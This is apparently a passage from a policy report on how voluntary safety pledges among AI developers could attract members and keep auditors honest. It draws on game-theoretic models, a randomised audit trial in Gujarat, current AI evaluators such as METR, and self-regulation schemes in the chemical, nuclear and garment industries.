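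These promises work partly because a team that refuses to make one can't benefit from the other's caution. The most successful committed teams are careful only with a partner that has also promised, and race against anyone else. A company could do the same by making its restraint depend on its rivals', which would give each rival a stronger reason to sign. This is harder with ten firms than with two, because a developer can't be careful towards the eight rivals that sign and careless towards the ninth that doesn't. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more teams but leave group promises to later work.

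They also argue that voluntary promises avoid over-regulation, since teams can still race when the risk is low. But in their model, a disaster harms only the team that caused it. If it also harmed the public, a race that suited both teams could still be a bad idea. No one in the model pays for the outside institution either, so the model can't show whether the teams would fund it themselves.

### How people behave in a race

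Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in a similar race. Paired participants each chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which the race had a one-in-five chance of ending each round. Unsafe choices brought higher pay and faster progress but raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

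The data didn't support the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

In the fullest versions of the analysis, an unsafe move by a rival multiplied a player's odds of making an unsafe move in the next round by about 1.8 or 1.9. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, though the evidence for this was weaker and depended on what else the analysis included. The researchers had not planned these tests in advance, so another experiment should confirm both patterns before anyone relies on them.

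None of the participants could sign a pledge, but if AI developers behave as they did, a fast outsider could tempt signatories to cheat even when the signatories' own costs and penalties haven't changed. Whether the enforcer publishes its audits might also matter. In the experiment by McEvoy and colleagues, audits and fines were private, so signatories couldn't see who had been caught. Publishing good results could reassure companies that their rivals are complying, but publishing a breach could encourage others to cheat too.

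### Paying firms to join or to comply

An enforcer with spare money could use it to reward companies for signing or to make sure they comply. Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, simulate this choice in a model where two firms each adopt one of two technologies. The firms do better if they choose different technologies, and they can promise in advance to do so. An institution with a fixed budget spends part of it on rewarding firms that make the promise, and the rest on either rewarding those that keep it or punishing those that don't.

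The best share of the budget to spend on participation depends on the market. When one technology was much more profitable than the other, spending more on participation did little good, and under a system of rewards it reduced coordination. When the two were closer in value, rewards worked well across a wide range of splits, up to about 90 per cent on participation. Punishment was more sensitive to the split and worked best with about 60 per cent on participation. Rewards usually did better than punishment, though not for every split and budget.

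This scheme has an outside budget and isn't a safety race. If signatories funded the rewards for joining, each would on average get back only what it had paid in, so the scheme is more useful when a government or donor can contribute. In the ten-firm example, a sponsor that paid half of each audit fee would affect firms as much as doubling the enforcement strength. At a strength of 1.4, where no self-financed pledge can form, the subsidy would make one possible with seven signatories. At a strength of 2, it would reduce the number needed from nine to six. A partial subsidy can thus allow a pledge to form that would otherwise fail, but it will reduce membership in one that would have formed anyway.

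### Audits that accuse honest firms

Once auditors can accuse the wrong company, a fine that is large enough to deter cheats may also deter honest companies from joining.

An informal forum model from 2026 gives a simple way to see this. Let V be what membership is worth to a developer, C the cost of complying, G the extra gain from cheating in secret, H the cost of hiding it and F the fine. A cheat has to pay the fine with probability p, and an honest signatory has to pay it by mistake with probability q. A developer that stays out gets zero. The payoffs from joining are then

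honest signatory: V − C − qF

cheat: V + G − H − pF.

Honesty pays better than cheating if

F > (G + C − H)/(p − q).

Honest membership pays better than staying out if

F < (V − C)/q.

The fine has to satisfy both conditions. In the model's example, V is 0.48, C is 0.20, G is 0.35, H is 0.10, p is 0.50 and q is 0.06, so the fine must be between 1.02 and 4.67. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI developers.

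More mistakes narrow the range of workable fines from both ends. If q doubles to 0.12, the fine must be between 1.18 and 2.33. When q reaches about 0.19, the range disappears, and every fine either fails to deter cheats or drives honest developers away. Raising p, the chance of catching a cheat, lowers the minimum fine without affecting the maximum, so better detection is safer than a heavier fine when auditors are unreliable.

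The example also assumes that membership is worth more when the pledge covers more of the industry. At a fine of 1.46, honest developers will join only if the pledge covers at least 36 per cent of the most advanced AI capacity. Doubling the rate of mistaken fines raises this minimum to 47 per cent.

The pledge of nine firms can withstand few such mistakes. Each signatory is only 0.033 better off than under the tax, so if it expects to lose more than that in mistaken fines, the pledge survives only if the tenth firm joins. With ten signatories, the margin is 0.06, and the pledge fails if expected losses exceed it. Some companies would leave at lower expected losses from fines, because a public accusation of cheating could cost them more in lost customers than the fine itself.

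### Penalties that a firm can escape

The computer deducted the students' fines, so they couldn't refuse to pay, but a company can dispute a fine, delay paying it or leave the pledge. The smaller the share of fines that signatories expect the enforcer to collect, the more members the pledge needs, and if the share is too small, the pledge cannot form.

Expulsion is a poor substitute. Suppose one of the nine signatories returns to its full level of risky activity, gains 0.056 and is expelled. If the tenth firm takes its place, the pledge survives and the expelled firm becomes an outsider, the best position to be in. If the tenth firm stays out, the pledge collapses and the expelled firm pays the tax, which leaves it 0.033 worse off per period than if it had stayed. Even if the enforcer were certain to catch it, a firm would have to care about at least two later periods for that loss to outweigh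 the gain.

Signatories could instead pay a deposit along with the audit fee, so that the enforcer holds the money before anyone can cheat. In the pledge of nine, the largest possible fine is 0.333, or about $33 million. If tying up that money costs a firm 5 per cent per period, the deposit adds 0.017 to its losses, and the pledge can still form with nine. At 10 per cent, it adds 0.033, just enough that the pledge needs a tenth firm. A start-up that raises money on worse terms than its larger rivals would be the first to find the deposit too expensive.

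## Paying the auditor without buying the verdict

A deposit guarantees that a company can pay a fine, but the enforcer can impose the fine only if an auditor reports a breach. In McEvoy and Stranlund's model, auditors have no reason to hide a breach, because no signatory can reduce the enforcer's income by complaining about a result.

If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor's next contract depends on keeping the client happy. For example, an auditor that makes a profit of $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years puts $10 million at risk by writing an unfavourable report. The developer also gains from leniency. In the pledge of nine firms, a signatory that went back to its full level of risky activity would earn an extra $5.6 million in each period its report stayed clean. The developer can reward leniency without offering a bribe,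 simply by renewing the contracts of auditors it finds easy to work with.

Fear of exposure might keep the auditor honest if the penalty is large enough. But if only one false report in five is discovered, the penalty for writing one must exceed $50 million to outweigh the $10 million, and few auditors could pay that much. It may be cheaper to have someone other than the developer award the contract.

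### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this idea with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, many highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported the results to the plant and the regulator.

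The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports, and no audit firm could keep the same plant for more than three consecutive years. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

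The two-year trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed in advance at 45,000 rupees |
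| Re-checks | Hardly any | Engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of readings, unannounced |

In the second year, the researchers also linked auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To see how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the colleges repeated readings at some of the plants that still used it. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the colleges' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29 per cent of readings.

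Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a passing reading. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from selecting better firms.

Plants under the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator usually kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under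 the old system, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

These results give a rough idea of how dishonest auditing would affect the ten-firm example. Under the old system, auditors passed about two-thirds of readings over the limit. If auditors missed that many breaches of a pledge, an enforcement strength of 2 would fall to about 0.7, and no self-financed pledge could form. Under the new system, they passed about one in seven, and at that rate the pledge of nine would survive.

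### What the trial can and cannot show about AI

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, because an auditor could take a higher fee and still skip the measurements if there were no re-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business without random assignment. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped just when accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence for that change, but the researchers didn't assign accuracy pay at random.

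The same audit firms became more honest when the rules changed, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI. It suggests that someone designing a pledge should worry more about auditors' contracts than about their character.

Re-checks will be harder to copy for AI. In Gujarat, a college could take the same measurement at the same outlet, usually within a couple of weeks. AI evaluators have few measurements that are as well established. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model will behave outside the test settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). If two evaluators disagree about how dangerous a model is, one may be lenient, or both may be honest. Re-checks will therefore work best for promises that are easy to verify,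 such as running a named test before release.

Gujarat also had about 40 audit firms to assign, while only a handful of organisations evaluate the most advanced AI. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, so an honest report had consequences. Honest reports on AI developers would achieve less if nobody acted on them.

The trial offers little evidence about whether companies would join a pledge, because the law required the audits and the plants under the new system didn't pay for them. About 70 per cent of those plants submitted audits each year, much the same as under the old system, so stricter auditing doesn't seem to have driven plants away. A company that can refuse to sign a pledge, and must pay for its audits if it signs, may react differently.

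### Choosing and paying the auditor

A pledge that lets each developer choose its own auditor is easy to join and easy to cheat on. An honest developer may still have good reason to want a say, since an auditor learns valuable secrets and may also work for the developer's rivals. The enforcer could draw an auditor at random from an approved list and let the developer reject one for a stated conflict of interest. If rejections were unlimited, the developer could keep rejecting auditors until it got a lenient one.

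Changing auditors often would waste effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as auditors of AI developers surely would.

The choice of who pays is harder. *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) proposes that leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members and providing the first money. This resembles the arrangement in McEvoy and Stranlund's model. But the Forum belongs to the developers, and its own report on the subject recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate". If the Forum also chose the auditors, the developers could collectively be lenient with themselves. It would be safer for the Forum to collect the money and an independent enforcer to spend it.

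Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and businesses that use AI in high-risk work. An insurer wants an accurate report because it loses money if it underestimates a risk. But it has little reason to pay for evidence about a disaster that would cost far more than its policy covers.

Credit ratings offer some evidence that who pays for an assessment affects its result. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake. Brundage and colleagues consider the evidence on alternative payment models too limited to recommend one, but want progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

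Paying through a common fund needn't cost an honest company more than hiring an equally thorough auditor itself. But thorough auditors may charge more than the market price. In Gujarat, the fixed fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying. If the designer of the ten-firm pledge had based the audit price on a market like that, the true enforcement strength would be about 1.07 instead of 2, and a pledge wouldn't form at that strength.

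A fund can also charge small companies less, which is difficult when each company hires its own auditor. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that expensive assessments could exclude smaller developers. Her firm sells AI assurance, so it would gain from wider participation.

Even without a common fund, a rule could limit how much of an auditor's income comes from any single client. Brundage and colleagues report that regulators in other industries often become concerned when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees. Such a limit would be hard to apply to AI, because an auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House Accord, and charged them equally, would receive about 17 per cent of its income from each.

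The timing of payment matters less, but it is easy to get right. A company that pays in advance can't withhold the fee if it dislikes the report. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and credit rating agencies required payment up front. Advance payment protects the current fee but not the next contract, so the pledge should also not let the company decide whether to renew. Paying in advance makes joining slightly harder for a start-up that is short of cash. Accuracy bonuses have to come later, but the enforcer can pay them without raising the average fee, as in Gujarat.

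### Who sees the report

The enforcer must see the audit's full findings, because a report that only the company sees doesn't deter violations. But this gives the company a reason to buy a good result, which it wouldn't have if a bad one stayed private and did it little harm. The other safeguards are therefore necessary.

Publishing audit findings would also let customers and rivals judge a signatory, but this may be what developers resist most. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR, a non-profit whose staff now work inside the company, publish its findings without approval, subject to narrow redactions that METR may challenge publicly.

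A limited right to redact audit reports makes it easier for companies to join a pledge, and it makes the published reports only slightly less honest as long as readers know that something has been removed. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The company would publish a summary, and the auditor would confirm that it was fair.

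An auditor must also be able to talk to staff. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who fear dismissal will tell an auditor less. A pledge could prevent such disputes by specifying in advance what staff may disclose and allowing private interviews, which METR has proposed.

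### Re-checking and dismissing the auditor

Re-checks make auditors more honest but make auditing more expensive. If a re-check costs as much as an audit, repeating one audit in five lowers the enforcement strength in the ten-firm example from 2 to 1.67, and all ten firms have to sign instead of nine. If the auditors still missed one breach in seven, the strength would be about 1.43, the lowest at which a pledge can form. A re-check also exposes a developer's secrets to a second group of people, although they could work on the developer's premises.

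Brundage and colleagues want governments to support a body that would audit the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. The AI version could inspect auditors' work, fine them and withdraw their accreditation. A pledge without government backing could remove an auditor from its list of approved auditors, but this would hurt only an auditor that earned much of its income from the pledge.

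The audited company should not be able to dismiss the auditor. If it can, even an auditor chosen at random and paid by a fund has a reason to please it. Companies need some protection in return, particularly against an auditor that demands money for a favourable report. The fixed fee in Gujarat limited what an auditor could ask for. A developer should also be able to report a leak or an obvious error to the enforcer, which could replace the auditor if the complaint was justified.

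A common fund can give the enforcer its own conflict of interest. If any signatory leaves the pledge of nine, the pledge ends and the enforcer loses its income. An enforcer that depends on next year's fees therefore has a reason to go easy on every signatory. Collecting several years' fees in advance would help, though some companies might then hesitate to join. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that the body overseeing auditors have many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

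### Who pays AI evaluators now

Evaluators now rely on a mix of donations, company fees and public money. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. It has a small contract with the European AI Office but is funded mainly by donations. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR raised $71 million in six months.

Developers do, however, give METR free use of their models. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, listed this among the organisation's conflicting incentives in an undated appeal for donations in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. Several developers offered free access for research even when METR wasn't doing a particular evaluation. Barnes also wrote that METR would accept some donations from developers' employees, so its current rule is stricter.

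Free access can influence an evaluator much as a fee can. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could end their access to future models. A pledge could reduce this pressure by requiring signatories to open their models to any approved auditor, while the common fund paid for the computing. Signatories would probably find that requirement harder to accept than having to pay.

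METR's critics also worry about personal ties. Some of its staff used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and according to El Destape, David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has questioned METR's links with people and investors connected to Anthropic. Experts are scarce, so excluding everyone who has worked for a developer might leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do limited technical work under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the company.

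Commercial assessors are entering the field too. Schellman already sells accredited AI assurance, and Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is working with Anthropic on model evaluations. The American accountants' institute, AICPA, and the company AIUC have combined a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties and submit to independent quality reviews. She points out that a firm that helped design a developer's safety controls can't judge them objectively. Schellman would probably benefit if developers had to use accredited assessors, but the conflict she describes is real.

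Government institutes don't need a developer's money because taxpayers fund them. But where testing is voluntary, a developer could still respond to an unwelcome report by withholding its next model from testing.

Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. In December 2025, METR and seven other organisations formed the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, bars payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a client. The standard doesn't stop companies from choosing their own evaluators.

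Anthropic has set conditions too. It wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It isn't obvious how the operational condition applies to METR's team, which uses Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal systems.

An independent auditor may still see too little. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluators or commercial assessors, propose the first of their four assurance levels as a minimum for all leading developers. This level corresponds to the best current practice, such as METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. At the second level, which they want the most advanced developers to reach soon, auditors would examine more of the company, see more confidential information and rely less on the company's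 statements. A pledge should specify the level it requires, because a company can't judge whether to join until it knows how much it will have to reveal.

### What an AI audit might cost

The going rate for an audit is hard to find because developers and evaluators usually negotiate confidential contracts, but staffing gives a rough idea. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had between 21 and 50 staff and that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff, so its £66 million a year is at most about £660,000 for each of them, including computing and other expenses.

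At that rate, a resident team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, would cost about £4 million a year. The true figure could be very different, because the institute does a lot besides auditing and a private body might pay higher salaries.

If such a team cost each signatory $5 million, or 0.05 in the ten-firm example, and the fines were large enough to deter any breach it found, the pledge would need only five signatories, the same number as when checks are free. The audit fee would therefore neither bring in more members nor prevent the pledge from forming. A large developer would probably worry more about the risk of exposing its secrets than about the fee, but a start-up earning $10 million a year would have to spend half of that on the same team.

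Finding enough auditors could be harder than finding the money to pay them. Placing a team of six at each of the six companies in the Accord would take 36 people, about twice Apollo's staff in January.

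## Getting firms to join and stay: what other industries show

Several industries have run voluntary safety schemes for long enough to show who joined, who left and whether conduct improved.

| Scheme | Who paid for checks | What a breach cost | Fallback | Membership | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, US chemicals, 1989–2004 | No compulsory outside checks | Pressure from other members | Stricter laws | 191 companies in 2000 | No clear cut in pollution, but fewer accidents |
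| Responsible Care from 2005 | Members | Loss of membership | Stricter laws | Nearly 1,200 plants in 2025 | No clear further gain |
| US chemical distributors' code | Members, at least for repeat audits | Loss of membership | Separate audits by each supplier | Nine memberships ended over on-site audits | No estimate |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Reactor operators | Dearer insurance, or a report to the regulator | Tighter regulation | Every US operator | Safer, but nothing to compare with |
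| Bangladesh Accord | Clothing brands | Binding arbitration | Public anger and boycotts | Over 200 brands | Most known hazards repaired |
| Bangladesh Alliance | Retailers | Expulsion | Public anger and boycotts | Under 30 retailers | Most known hazards repaired |
| US 33/50 programme | No checks | Nothing | Ordinary inspections | 1,294 of 10,167 companies invited | Disputed |

### Responsible Care before outside checks

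In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

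The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members had to keep reducing their waste, but they could meet this requirement by using less office paper. Each member assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel a member that ignored the programme, but it never did, partly because antitrust law restricts how competitors may punish one another.

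King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical firms, of which 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members made up about a tenth of the firms but owned a third of the plants. Large and well-known firms were more likely to belong, and so were firms that polluted more than their size and products would predict. A dirty firm had more to fear from lawsuits and regulators, and after an accident it could cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

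King and Lenox found no evidence that members reduced their toxic emissions faster than other firms. But firms that join may differ from other firms in ways that also affect pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by predicting each firm's membership from the characteristics of its other plants, which should have no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In some versions of their analysis, it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7 to 9 per cent, about as much as the industry normally cuts in a year.

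The programme did better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar method on 2,963 plants and found that membership made accidents less likely. Members may have worked harder on preventing accidents because explosions are more likely than slow leaks to make the news.

The industry's reputation benefited too. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others after the programme began. A pledge can therefore be worth joining because it protects the industry's reputation, even if it does little to change what members do.

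### What compulsory certification changed

Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that members could ask for an outside review from the mid-1990s, and that about half had done so by July 2000. The reviewers checked, for example, that a company had a plan for transport accidents, but not that the plan worked. The company decided who saw the report. The association also began to tell a committee of its board which members were slow, and the committee urged those members to do more. Some firms reportedly resigned under this pressure.

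Meanwhile, the law came to require most of what Responsible Care did. Quality Digest reports that 87 per cent of the programme went beyond legal requirements in 1988 but only 25 per cent in 2002. Few outsiders recognised the programme, and some were calling for independent oversight. After an intense internal debate, the association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Each member had to have accredited auditors inspect its headquarters and some of its plants by the end of 2007, and then every three years.

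Of these cases, this one comes closest to a before-and-after test of self-financed auditing. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) compared emissions at 409 plants owned by members and 526 other chemical plants between 1996 and 2010. Emissions fell in both groups. In the simplest analysis they fell slightly more at certified plants, but the evidence was marginal and did not hold up in other versions. A gap between the groups did appear in 2009 and 2010, so certification may work slowly, though the recession that ended in mid-2009 could also have affected the two groups differently. The published version of the paper covers 821 plants and finds no discernible effect on average.

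Certification doesn't seem to have prevented accidents either. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no statistically significant effect at 1,136 plants (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*).

One reason may be that auditors certified a company's system for managing pollution, and a company can have a good system and still pollute. The auditors also worked for the companies they certified, as auditors did under the old system in Gujarat. These results therefore count more against weak audits than against charging members for them.

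The studies can't show whether the cost of certification drove members away. To keep the two groups separate, Vidovic and colleagues left out plants that moved into or out of the programme and counted a firm as a member only if it had obtained certification. A firm that resigned to avoid the audit would be missing from their data.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member plants undergo outside audits and that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6 per cent since 2017. This decline is weak evidence of the audits' effect, because emissions at other companies' plants were also falling in the earlier study.

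### Distributors who refused to be audited

Chemical distributors provide better evidence on which firms leave when audits begin. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check the distributors that handled their products, so a distributor with many suppliers could face a different audit from each one. In 1991 the distributors' trade association launched its own code, then tightened its checks in stages. Nash records what happened to membership at each stage.

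| Year | What members had to do | Memberships lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Assess themselves | Several suspended, all of which later rejoined |
| 1994–95 | Send their policies to an outside verifier | Three ended |
| 1998 onwards | Accept an outside audit on site | Nine ended |

More firms refused as the checks became more demanding. But auditors had completed over 120 inspections by April 2000, so the nine firms were at most about 7 per cent of the membership.

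These departures don't contradict McEvoy and Stranlund's theory, in which audit fees increase membership because the pledge would collapse without the extra firms. The distributors' code could continue without any particular member, so no firm had to join to save it. It is also unclear whether the nine left because of the cost. They may have disliked having inspectors on site, or feared what the inspectors would find.

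Many of the distributors that stayed saw a common outside audit as a reason to join, because it would replace the separate audits their suppliers demanded. A large AI developer might also see an audit as a reason to join if it could satisfy the developer's customers, its insurer and several governments at once.

A group of 18 manufacturers wanted more information than the common audit provided, so they paid for a further inspection of distributors that handled particularly hazardous chemicals. The common audit confirmed that a distributor had a written procedure for unloading trucks, whereas the further inspection described how its workers actually unloaded them. The manufacturers had a reason to want accurate results, but Nash's account doesn't show that the inspections were more thorough because the manufacturers paid for them.

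### Nuclear operators who cannot afford to stay out

American reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. They pay for it through membership dues, and every operator belongs. Its inspectors visit each plant about every two years and rate its performance. The institute keeps the ratings confidential but shares them with the operators' chief executives, so an operator's peers know when it performs poorly.

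A bad rating can also cost an operator money, because the operators' mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The insurer covers only operators that belong to the institute. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists both methods, individually priced premiums and conditional cover, among the ways an insurer can make its customers more careful.

The institute can share its assessment of a plant with the federal regulator, which has the power to close reactors. King and Lenox note that it has done this twice, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. This gives a private enforcer access to a far heavier penalty than any it could impose itself.

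Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after 1979, but the regulator also tightened its rules, and there were no outsiders to compare with the members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that schemes in concentrated industries are often hard to evaluate because nearly every firm joins at the same time. A pledge that all the leading AI developers signed at once would have the same problem.

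The institute shows that firms will accept inspections they pay for themselves, and keep accepting them for decades, if they would lose their insurance by staying out. Because membership has always been complete, its record can't show whether the dues attracted any members.

### Two agreements for Bangladesh's factories

In 2012, labour groups were trying to persuade clothing brands to pay for independent safety inspections of factories in Bangladesh. Their agreement would take effect only when four brands had signed. Only the American company PVH and the German retailer Tchibo signed, so it never took effect.

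In April 2013 the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, dozens of brands had signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a stronger version of an earlier agreement, and more than 200 eventually joined. Inspections were no cheaper than before, but refusing to pay for them now hurt brands much more because customers knew where their clothes came from.

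The Accord was a five-year contract between the brands and trade unions. Brands paid according to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. They also promised to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. The inspectors worked for the Accord, which published their findings. Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, and the two cases they brought ended in settlements, one for more than $2 million.

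A group of North American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, objected to this legal exposure. In July 2013 they founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which began with 17 members and never reached 30. Its members also paid for inspections, up to $1 million a year each, but unions could not take them to arbitration.

The agreement with the heavier penalties thus attracted many more members, though not necessarily because brands prefer heavier penalties. Most Accord members were European companies, which were more used to dealing with unions, while American retailers worried more about lawsuits. Members of both schemes paid for the inspections, so comparing the two can't show what happens when someone else pays.

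By both schemes' own figures, factories eventually repaired about nine in ten of the hazards that inspectors found. Many factories supplied members of both schemes, and the Bangladeshi government was also inspecting factories at the time, so it is hard to say how much either scheme achieved alone.

The brands were paying for inspections of other companies, so a brand that received a bad report could tell the factory to make repairs or lose its orders. An AI developer that received a bad report would have to change its own plans. Nash suspects that industry codes work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. In AI, the large customers and cloud providers that developers depend on may be best placed to do this, although some cloud providers also own or invest in developers.

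### A free programme that most companies ignored

The US Environmental Protection Agency started the 33/50 programme in 1991. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. A company joined by submitting a plan. Joining was free, the agency did not audit the plans, and companies faced no penalty for missing the target.

The agency first invited the 509 largest polluters and then 4,534 other companies (Innes and Sam, 2008, *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*). By 1995 it had invited 10,167 companies. Only 1,294 of them, or 13 per cent, had joined, but they accounted for 59 per cent of the emissions in 1990.

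In Innes and Sam's sample of 325 manufacturers, companies that had recently faced enforcement action were about 12 percentage points more likely to join. Companies in industries that faced boycotts may also have been more likely to join, but the evidence was weaker.

Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995, membership had reduced inspections at a company's plants by 37 per cent and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44 per cent, although the agency said that joining would not affect how it enforced the law. Companies under scrutiny seem to have expected some leniency in return for joining, and to have received it.

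Researchers disagree about how much the programme reduced pollution. Between 1990 and 1996, members' emissions of the 17 chemicals fell by 59 per cent and non-members' by 43 per cent. Innes and Sam estimate that the programme cut members' emissions by more than 45 per cent of their 1990 level, mostly in the first year. Of the two earlier studies they cite, one put the effect below 19 per cent and the other found none after allowing for the general decline in emissions. Innes and Sam's estimate looks high, because it implies that without the programme members would have cut their emissions much less than non-members did.

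Without audits or a shared target that would trigger a tax, the programme can't test the theory of self-financed auditing. It does show that a pledge can cost almost nothing to join and still attract few companies if most have little to gain from it.

### Cheap to join or costly to refuse

Firms may join because membership is cheap or because staying out would be worse, and the two reasons can produce equally long lists of members. Firms that joined only because it was cheap have little reason to stay when membership becomes more demanding.

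Some members of Responsible Care took the programme much more seriously than others. Nash describes interviews with 16 medium-sized firms in 1995. Some said the programme had hardly changed what they did, and others used it mainly for publicity. Another group had involved their designers and product managers, and a few described it as a completely new way of thinking. The association counted all of them equally as members.

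The American textile industry had a voluntary environmental code with no outside checks. About a third of the trade association's members adopted it, and they tended to be suppliers of companies such as Gap and Levi's, which had codes of their own. Even where membership required little of them, firms seem to have joined mainly because a customer cared about such codes.

The nuclear operators, most of the distributors and the brands that signed the Accord had much to lose by refusing, and they accepted expensive or intrusive checks. They most resemble the firms in McEvoy and Stranlund's model, which sign only because they would lose more under the fallback. A designer can find out what kind of support a pledge has by announcing the audits before asking for signatures.

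### Why no case isolates the audit bill

None of these industries allows a clean measurement of how paying for audits affects membership. That would require comparing similar pledges with the same audits, penalties and fallback, some funded by their members and others by a government or donor. In these industries, several other influences on membership changed along with the audits.

Firms may pay for audits because their buyers demand them. In September 1999, Ford and General Motors announced that their main suppliers would need certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The chemical association later offered a combined audit that satisfied both ISO 14001 and Responsible Care. A firm may have paid for this audit only to keep selling to carmakers.

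Insurance has a similar effect. A reactor operator that objected to the institute's dues would have to weigh them against losing its insurance, so its continued membership is weak evidence of what it thinks of the dues.

The threat of regulation encouraged chemical companies to join Responsible Care. Most of its requirements later became law, so the programme demanded less additional restraint just as its audits became compulsory. If membership held steady after 2005, these reduced demands could have hidden the effect of making members pay for audits.

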